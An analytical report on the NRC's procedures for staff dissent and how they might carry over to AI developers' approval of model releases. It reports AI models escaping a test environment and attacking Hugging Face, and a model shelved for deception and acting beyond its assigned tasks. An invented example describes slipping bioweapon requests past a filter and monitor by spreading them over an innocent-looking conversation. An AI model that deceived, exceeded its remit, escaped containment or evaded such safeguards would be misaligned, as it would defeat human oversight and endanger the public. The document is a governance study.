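| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11 to 15 business days |
| DPO | Goal of 135 business days | 30 days | 11 to 21 business days |

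In the first column, the 59 days is an average of actual times, which the agency compiled from several sources and called the best available information. The 135 days was a goal that the agency sometimes missed, so meeting the new DPO target would be an even bigger change than the table suggests.

Nuclear News described three main ways of saving time:

- A screening tool ranks each issue by safety significance, and the agency spends more effort on the more significant ones.
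- Before starting a review, staff check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. If it has, they don't repeat the work.
- The people assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Previously they fitted it around their normal jobs.

The NRC had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. The agency can evidently meet its target in some cases, but two cases are too few to show that it usually will. The average also doesn't show how difficult the objections were, whether the filers were satisfied or whether the documents changed. It could be short because the objections were simple, such as a disagreement about one sentence in an inspection report, or because the agency answered complicated objections carelessly.

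### Which of the 2020 steps survive

The NRC does not appear to have published a revised directive. The latest public text on non-concurrences is still its November 2020 directive, which contains none of the new targets. In July 2025 the agency said it would start with interim policy changes and update the directives to match. The last interim policy for non-concurrences stayed in force for more than seven years.

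The public descriptions of the new process cover only some of the 2020 steps.

| Step in 2020 | Status after the changes |
|---|---|
| Employees try to settle the matter informally | Kept; the 2025 plan added the Open Door Policy |
| Non-concurrences are for drafts, DPOs for established positions | Kept |
| The programme manager screens cases for eligibility | The NRC added checks for safety significance and repeated issues |
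| The filer and coordinator agree on a summary | No public change |
| Other reviewers receive the completed form | No public change |
| The signer normally waits for the approver's decision | No public change |
| The filer can ask for a written evaluation | Unclear for issues that staff rate as low |

"No public change" may mean that the step is the same as before or that the agency changed it in internal guidance. The difference matters for the agreed summary and for sending the form to other reviewers. Both steps can catch mistakes that the approver would miss, but they take time, so a manager trying to finish in 11 days would have a reason to shorten them.

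It is also unclear what became of the plan to close low-rated issues without further action. Staff could still write a short explanation when they close an issue, which would be enough for some objections. But if they close a case before anyone has examined the filer's argument, the rating alone determines the outcome. An employee who thinks the agency has underestimated a risk would probably also disagree with the rating.

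The check for repeated issues could deny employees the second chance that a DPO gave Ma and Peck if the NRC treats a failed non-concurrence as having already dealt with the issue. The agency could avoid this by counting an issue as repeated only if it appeared in an earlier DPO, as its 2023 directive does.

### The case for speed

Mike King, the EDO, argued that many differing views have little safety significance and that the agency shouldn't spend years on minor ones. He said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. This is plausible if most of the old 59 days was waiting time. A reviewer who spent a quarter of each day on a case would do about 15 full days of work in that time, and could do the same work in 15 days by working on it full time. The NRC's separate account for time spent on differing views may well include the figures needed to test this, but the agency hasn't published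 them.

Using full-time reviewers would not take much staff time either. If two people spent 15 days on each of ten cases a year, the agency would need 300 working days, or less than a year and a half of one person's time.

Filers could also benefit. If the engineer in the generator case had her non-concurrence rejected after 15 business days and her DPO decided after another 21, the two reviews would take a little over seven weeks, compared with about nine months under the old figures. The utility might not yet have started a long repair, so a quick DPO decision could be more useful to her than a more careful one that arrived after the generator had been out of service several times.

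Former NRC officials made a similar case at a June 2025 workshop, which Lutz and Cole (2025) reported for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*. Participants valued the formal processes, and a former branch chief recalled that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without DPOs. But they also thought that minor issues could take up too much effort, and that some filers only wanted their view on record. They suggested narrowing each case at the start and creating "off-ramps", or ways to settle a case before it escalated.

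These are sensible suggestions, but they came mostly from people who had been in charge. Of the 26 former positions that Lutz and Cole list, 18 are commissioners, EDOs or other senior executives, and only one is an engineer. Harrison found a split between deciders and filers, so a workshop with more former filers might have had different priorities. One participant complained that DPOs drag on because managers "aren't technical enough to quash staff". This participant assumed that the objections are weak, in which case a manager with more expertise could answer them faster.

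The workshop took an NRC procedure for inspectors as its model for handling minor issues. If an inspector is unsure whether something is part of a plant's licence requirements, and the possible safety effect is very low, the inspector can record the reasons and stop. The agency can look again if new information appears. The procedure works best for a specific piece of equipment in one plant, where specialists can estimate the risk. It is harder to apply to a disagreement about the meaning of a regulation, which might affect one reactor or dozens.

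### The BWRX-300 case under the new deadlines

The dates in the BWRX-300 case show where the time went.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Business days from the date on the form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Bhatt and Patton enter non-concurrences | 27 before |
| 21 March | Date on the filers' original text | 18 before |
| 16 April | Date on Form 757 | 0 |
| 22 April | A supervisor signs the last dated Section B | 4 after |
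| 11 June | The lawyers accept the letter, with comments | 39 after |
| 13 June | The filers update their objection | 41 after |
| 14 July | Bowman decides | 60 after |
| 31 July | The NRC issues the letter | 73 after |

If the new target had applied from 16 April, Bowman would have had to decide by 7 May. The lawyers didn't record their position on the letter until five weeks after that date, and the filers updated their objection two days later. Bowman would therefore have ruled on an earlier version of the objection, perhaps without the lawyers' final comments, which were probably important because the dispute was about the meaning of a regulation.

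The lawyers might have answered sooner with a deadline. Lutz and Cole's participants complained that the Office of the General Counsel is not bound by schedules when it helps staff. But the office doesn't report to the EDO, so King can't shorten its reviews just by giving his own staff less time.

However, more time did not guarantee more scrutiny. The filers put a great deal of work into the precedents, but Bowman decided not to review them in detail. Bowman could have made that decision on the tenth day as easily as on the sixtieth, so a faster process would have produced the same answer to that part of the objection several weeks sooner.

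This case would also be awkward to rate by safety significance. The letter approved no reactor, and no BWRX-300 was operating in the United States, so the immediate risk was close to zero. Staff might therefore have rated the issue low and closed it under the 2025 plan. But the letter could affect which equipment GE-Hitachi built to the highest standard, and the filers feared that other companies would use the same reading. The 2014 directive sensibly listed complexity separately from safety significance, since an issue can be hard to resolve before anyone is in danger. The 2026 targets, as Nuclear News described them, vary only with significance.

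The check for repeated issues would also have been hard to apply. The filers thought Bowman's earlier decision covered much the same question and supported them, while Bowman thought it applied only to a different review. Staff would have had to settle that disagreement, which was a large part of the case, before they could tell whether the objection was a repeat.

Cutting the formal review from 60 business days to 15 would have saved about nine weeks of GE-Hitachi's 324-day wait for its letter. More than half of that wait passed before anyone entered a non-concurrence. The nine weeks probably did not delay the first American plant that would use the design, which the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build at Clinch River. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards held its first subcommittee meeting on the plant's construction permit on 20 August 2025, almost three weeks after the NRC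 issued the letter, and finished its safety review in June 2026. The delay could still have mattered to GE-Hitachi, which needed to know how to classify its equipment while it was designing the plant.

On this evidence, a 15-day target seems reasonable for most objections but too short for one like this, unless the approver can extend it. The public accounts of the 2026 process don't mention extensions. Without one, an approver might skip the outside expert, whom Bowman consulted voluntarily.

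A deadline can also shift work into the period before the clock starts. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) warned against this in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a study of NRC reform. Writing about licensing in general, they noted that agencies without enough staff have met short deadlines by delaying that start. The same could happen with non-concurrences. In the BWRX-300 case, 27 business days passed between the first entries on the concurrence page and the date on the form. If the agency requires Open Door meetings before it accepts a form, its official processing times could fall sharply while employees wait almost as long as before.

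### What happened after March 2026

The two pilots appear to be the only results the NRC has made public, and it has not published a survey of how staff view the new process. Soon after the revision, the Commission settled the matter behind another non-concurrence. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 25 March, it approved the inspection changes, including the screening criteria that had drawn an objection the previous autumn. The public memorandum does not discuss the objection, which was enclosed with the staff's paper.

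The agency has also had to introduce the process during a period of upheaval. It completed its restructuring in June, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), and Longstreth and colleagues cited reports that it lost more than 10 percent of its workforce in the first year of Trump's second term. Meeting the fast targets depends on taking experienced people off other work for up to three or four weeks, which will be harder if a specialised branch has lost two of its five engineers and one of the remaining three filed the objection.

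In September two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO about the changes it was making under Executive Order 14300, together with management's responses. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, gave the agency 15 days to reply. The NRC was then working on 27 new rules and 71 guidance documents under the order, so the files could show how managers answered objections to some of its most important decisions. The request did not cover objections about individual licensing matters, such as the BWRX-300 letter.

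## What the process suggests for approving AI models

Companies approve AI models for release much as the NRC approves a licence amendment. Specialists test a model, colleagues combine the results into a report, and executives use the report to decide whether to release the model. A specialist who thinks the report is wrong is in a similar position to the engineer in the generator case. Neither the NRC nor the companies below have proposed using the non-concurrence process for AI models, so any account of how it would work there is inferred from the two sets of rules.

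### Who approves a release

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their sign-off chains. OpenAI's is in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* and an announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's is in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the findings | Staff prepare one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards | Subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report |
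| Who reviews them | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company | Other employees and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's recommendation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
| Who oversees the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of the directors |

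The written findings determine which requirements apply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. A model with this rating needs stronger safeguards, even during development. A dispute over the rating would therefore resemble the BWRX-300 dispute over the meaning of "safety-related".

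OpenAI's chain may have changed since 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In the breach, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

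Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The procedure in the table applies to the Risk Reports, so a release may not coincide with a full round of internal feedback. A non-concurrence has to be an objection to a document, so a developer that wanted to copy the NRC would first need to define the set of documents that people approve for each release.

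At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the rules, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must also approve a documented safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before the company deploys a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's April 2026 version, calls its new governance section "thin" and objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgment.

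### What developers publish about disagreement

Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in a draft Risk Report. It sends their feedback with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide. The board and the Trust receive the feedback after the decision. The policy does not require anyone to respond to the feedback.

Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they want. In February 2026 the company gave them a way to ask informally about possible breaches, according to Anthropic (2026). An engineer who thinks her colleagues followed every rule but reached the wrong conclusion isn't alleging a breach, so her main way to raise the concern is the feedback. The NRC also distinguishes differing views from allegations of misconduct, but it has a formal procedure for each.

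OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. The framework contains no procedure for a reviewer who disagrees.

OpenAI's closest published equivalent to a non-concurrence applies to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for what developers should document before continuing a major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Another team member must look for flaws in the safety case and give an independent view of the risk in a "dissent report", as the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team must respond. The case then goes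 to senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

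Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A model that rarely asks for directions needs less help but also has more chances to do something nobody authorised. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about how much independence to allow, although the model's deception would be harder to defend.

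The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's chain can stop a launch. But the head of safety systems publicly supported the outcome, so the decision is weaker evidence about what happens when one person objects and everyone else is ready to approve, which is when a non-concurrence matters most.

A product engineer could also use the same procedure to object to a cancellation, for example if they thought testers had mistaken useful initiative for disobedience. The NRC accepts non-concurrences from people who want less caution as well as those who want more, and a developer should too. If the next model behaved the same way and managers wanted to relax the standard, they could check whether the company had rejected the same argument a few months earlier.

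### When to allow an objection, and from whom

At the NRC, an employee can file once the formal package starts going to reviewers, and the signer normally has to wait for the answer before signing. An AI developer that allowed objections only to a model's release would miss some of the most serious risks. Months before OpenAI's models escaped testing, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about weak security, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Because the harm came before the release, a right to object only to the release would have come too late to prevent it.

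OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into those for research, internal use and release to customers. A developer could require a signed approval before each stage, and staff could then object to any of them.

It would also help to prepare an alternative before an objection arrives, because accepting an objection is much easier when the company still has something to launch. OpenAI did this in 2024, when it had little time to test GPT-4o. A company representative told The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if late tests of the new one turned up anything alarming.

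The NRC also specifies who has the right to file a non-concurrence. Applied to the approval of an AI model, its rule would cover everyone who ran a test, even if a manager later rewrote the result, and everyone responsible for a safeguard that the report relies on. If feedback is by invitation instead, the person organising the review may decide whom to ask.

The NRC excludes contractors from the non-concurrence process. This would be a poor rule for AI developers to copy, because they increasingly rely on outsiders for difficult tests. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with assessors from four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols with a section on resolving disputes. An outside tester who disagrees with the company's summary of a test should be able to attach an objection to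 it, through either those protocols or a process like the NRC's.

NRC staff formally object to at most about one decision in two hundred. At that rate, a developer that made 20 major approvals a year would see at most about one objection a decade. Approving a powerful new model is probably more contentious than approving a routine licence amendment, so the rate should be higher, but a company that makes few decisions still can't count on staff to volunteer objections.

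OpenAI's dissent report avoids this problem because somebody has to write one every time. It may also carry less stigma, since the writer can say they were assigned to criticize. But the assigned critic may not know about the flaw that worries an engineer on another team, or may not care much about the result. A developer could use both methods, assigning a critic to every major approval and giving anyone else involved the right to file separately.

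### Answering the objection and showing it to others

The NRC's requirement for a written answer would have changed the exchange about OpenAI's security. "We need to launch on time" explains why someone wants to proceed, but not whether the tests are secure. It would look inadequate on a form where managers must explain why a document needs no change. A manager could still write a bad answer, but would have to sign it. The filer and the coordinator should agree on a summary before the manager answers, as they do at the NRC.

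Recirculation might be the most useful feature to copy. Developers protect models with several safeguards, often handled by different teams. One team may assume that users can't get past a filter, while the filter team assumes that monitoring will catch anyone who does. An objection to one safeguard can therefore expose a mistake in the case for another. OpenAI already records conditions that could undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. Reviewers could check whether a new objection shows that one of those conditions now holds.

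At the NRC, other reviewers receive the completed form only after rapid resolution has failed and the coordinator has written an answer. An AI developer with two weeks until a launch should probably send the objection to other reviewers immediately. The filer would lose some privacy, but other teams would have more time to check their assumptions.

### Who should decide, and what they should read

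The NRC's approver is normally one level above the person who signs the document. An AI developer has few levels above the signer. If the head of safety signs a report, the next person up may be the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. Moving the decision up a level is useful only if the person there has less of a stake in the outcome.

Anthropic's policy contains a possible solution, though it serves a different purpose there. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a Risk Report themselves. But if an important part of their case is that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve it too. A developer could similarly require its board to approve any release made despite an unresolved objection to a major safety finding. It would need to define "major" carefully, or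 directors would spend their time on disputes about wording.

OpenAI's training guidelines are stronger than the NRC's rules in that any one of the reviewers can stop a run. The reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Suppose each of these three has an even chance of recognising a fatal flaw. If they judged independently, there would be a seven in eight chance that at least one would recognise it. In practice they read the same safety case and dissent report, so they are likely to miss the same things. The engineer who found the flaw has no veto and has to persuade one of them.

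When a disputed paper goes to the Commission, NRC staff enclose the form so that Commissioners can read the filer's own words before they vote. Anthropic comes close by sending the internal feedback to the two people who decide. Its board and Trust normally receive the feedback only after approval, when they are left to choose whether to question a decision already made. The policy also doesn't specify whether they see the original comments or a summary. A summary might save busy directors time, but its writer could easily turn "this test is invalid" into "some staff suggested further testing".

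### Objecting after the release

A second route for objections, like the NRC's DPO, could be more valuable for AI than it is for reactors. Customers start producing evidence about a model within hours of its release, while an earthquake that tests a shield building may never happen. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the company can restrict it the same day. The company loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy. An objection to releasing weights therefore deserves more scrutiny before the release.

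The second route would have to be fast. Gangwar reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, released two more models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A panel that took 135 business days, the NRC's old goal, would have finished after customers had moved on to later models. Its findings could still be useful if the later models had the same safeguards and someone were responsible for applying the findings to them.

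Anthropic's external reviewers could serve as such a panel. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, including on any points where they disagree. Anthropic requires a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models capable of automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but an employee can't. A developer could let an employee's unresolved objection trigger one.

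### A disputed safeguard in March 2027

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 18 March 2027. A filter reads users' messages and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. If a message looks suspicious but not bad enough to block, the filter lets it through and alerts a monitoring team, which can close the user's account. The company, the people and all the numbers are invented.

According to the safeguards report, testers sent the filter 2,000 dangerous requests. It let 20 through but alerted the monitoring team to 18 of them. The other two, or 0.1 percent of the total, succeeded without anyone noticing.

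An engineer who helped with the tests thinks this is misleading, because a careful attacker wouldn't ask for everything in one message. She ran 150 tests of her own, spreading the request over a long conversation in which each step looked innocent, and obtained the dangerous information in 18 of them, or 12 percent. The head of the safeguards team, who will sign the report, left this result out as preliminary. The engineer files an objection and asks the company to delay the launch until the filter can read whole conversations.

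| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The safeguards report goes to reviewers |
| 4 March | The engineer files her objection, and every reviewer receives it |
| 8 March | She and a coordinator from another team agree on a summary |
| 9 March | The coordinator circulates a draft answer |
| 11 March | The head of monitoring withdraws agreement to the report |
| 19 March | The safeguards team finishes a better filter and repeats the engineer's tests |
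| 23 March | The approver, a vice-president above the signer, decides |
| 24 March | The chief executive reads the objection with the report and approves the launch |
| 25 March | The company launches the model, a week late |

In the draft answer, the coordinator accepts the 12 percent figure but points out that monitoring catches nine in ten requests that get past the filter. That would leave 1.2 percent, which the signer considers tolerable.

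The head of monitoring reads this, checks the records of the 18 conversations, and finds that none produced an alert. The nine-out-of-ten figure came from single messages that looked slightly suspicious, so it doesn't apply to conversations in which every message looks innocent. The unnoticed success rate is still 12 percent, ten times the figure in the draft answer and 120 times the figure in the report. The engineer had found the hole in the filter, but she didn't know how monitoring worked, so she couldn't have corrected the coordinator's arithmetic.

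With the new filter, three of 150 test conversations, or 2 percent, succeed unnoticed. The vice-president accepts that rate. The engineer welcomes the improvement but still objects, because such a small test can't rule out a true rate of almost 6 percent. She wants to test 1,000 conversations before the launch. The vice-president decides to run them after it, and the chief executive agrees after reading both arguments.

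The larger test finishes on 16 April, and 45 conversations (4.5 percent) succeed. The engineer now has significant new information, so she or he uses the second route. A small panel from outside the launch team recommends limiting detailed biology answers to verified customers until the filter improves, and the company makes the change the next day.

The first review took 13 business days, within the NRC's 2026 target for non-concurrences. It delayed the company by a week and removed most of the danger. But it also left customers relying for three weeks on a safeguard that failed more than twice as often as the last test had suggested, so the engineer had good reason to keep objecting.

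This case suits the process because the two sides could settle most of their dispute by running a test. They might find it much harder to agree on whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested.

### A company judging its own product

The NRC judges the safety of reactors that other organizations run. It has been under political pressure to decide faster, but it doesn't earn money when a plant opens. An AI developer earns money from the model it is judging, and its employees may own shares, so the filer, the coordinator and the approver could all gain from a launch. Referring the decision to someone more senior doesn't remove this conflict.

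Special duties for directors could help. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. The commitment strengthens the case for sending serious disputes to the board, though it helps an engineer less if the objection never gets past a vice-president.

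Developers also have fewer fixed standards than the NRC. John Ma could argue from a building code for concrete and Michael Peck from the terms of a licence, though both lost. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI relies partly on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Both positions are reasonable for a technology changing this quickly, but they let a manager answer almost any objection by saying that the evidence as a whole points the other way.

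### Job security and secrecy

Many NRC employees fear the consequences of objecting even though they have civil-service protection. Private companies can usually dismiss employees much more easily. The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

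Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of a leak and said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed. Their account is one side of a disputed dismissal, so it can't establish whether OpenAI acted fairly. But the uncertainty they describe would discourage people from filing objections, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

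The NRC's directive sets out when a filer may discuss an open case with the agency's outside advisory committee. An AI developer could similarly list the outside experts whom an objector may consult and the information those experts may see. Employees would then know what they could share and with whom, and the company could protect its secrets without relying on unwritten norms.

Some written protections already exist. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. These rules fit an employee reporting a danger or a violation better than one who merely thinks a colleague's test was too small, and who may not know whether the problem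 is serious until somebody examines it.

Some objections are also too broad for a process attached to one document. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny quoted his argument that the company's method of learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson could have objected to a particular report, but improving that report wouldn't have resolved a complaint about the whole approach. An employee with that kind of concern needs something closer to a DPO, decided by people who can change company policy.

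Outsiders would also see much less than they do at the NRC. The Freedom of Information Act, which campaigners have used to obtain internal NRC documents, doesn't apply to private companies. A developer could keep every objection secret unless a court or regulator forced its release or someone leaked it.

Publishing the forms in full would be unwise, because a detailed objection to a biological-weapons filter could help people get past it. A company could instead let its external reviewers read all the objections and publish how many were filed, how many led to changes, and what they think of the company's answers. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewers, but they would learn more about how often objections succeed than they can from the NRC's public forms.

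### Written dissent in court

An objection can become evidence against the company. If customers misuse the model in the invented case, lawyers for the victims would want the form in which an engineer predicted the failure and a vice-president chose to launch anyway. Federal law largely shields the NRC from damages claims over its licensing judgments, so its managers have less reason to worry about creating such evidence.

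Company lawyers might respond by telling staff to raise concerns only in conversation, or by asking to approve the wording of every form. They might also run the process themselves to try to keep it confidential. Each would reduce the legal risk but weaken the review. The head of monitoring in the example corrected the coordinator only because the draft answer was in writing and went to other teams.

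The record can also protect the company, because a careful answer, a new filter and a repeated test are evidence that managers took the warning seriously. Even without a form, staff may leave a written trail, as the two OpenAI employees did with their emails. If a company documents only its own reasons for accepting a risk, a court might find that record less convincing if it later learned that staff had disagreed and nobody had written down why.

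Still, any objection that managers reject and events later support creates legal risk. A developer should expect pressure to tone these objections down and decide in advance that lawyers can check a form for privileged or dangerous information but can't soften the filer's argument.

### Keeping the process from becoming a ritual

A short release schedule can encourage people to treat dissent as a formality. The assigned critic might copy most of the previous report, the training team might paste in its previous response, and the executives might sign both. A company could then produce a dissent report for every model without anyone having seriously looked for a flaw. Voluntary objections can also become a formality. If managers answer every form politely but never change anything, employees may file only to protect themselves from blame.

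Bu reported that OpenAI's guidelines make safety part of the performance reviews of leaders responsible for training. This gives those leaders a reason to read a dissent report, but it could also make them prefer a mild one. The result depends on whether the company rewards leaders for finding problems or for having none on record.

AI developers could test the quality of their decisions more directly than the NRC can. The filer and the approver could each record a prediction to compare with later evidence. In the example, the engineer might have predicted that 6 percent of the long conversations would succeed, and the vice-president 2 percent. The rate in the larger test was 4.5 percent, so the engineer was closer. One result proves little, and some disputes don't lead to a testable prediction. But if assigned critics made predictions too, a developer would collect several dozen within a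 few years, and its board could see whether managers regularly underestimated the risks they had accepted.
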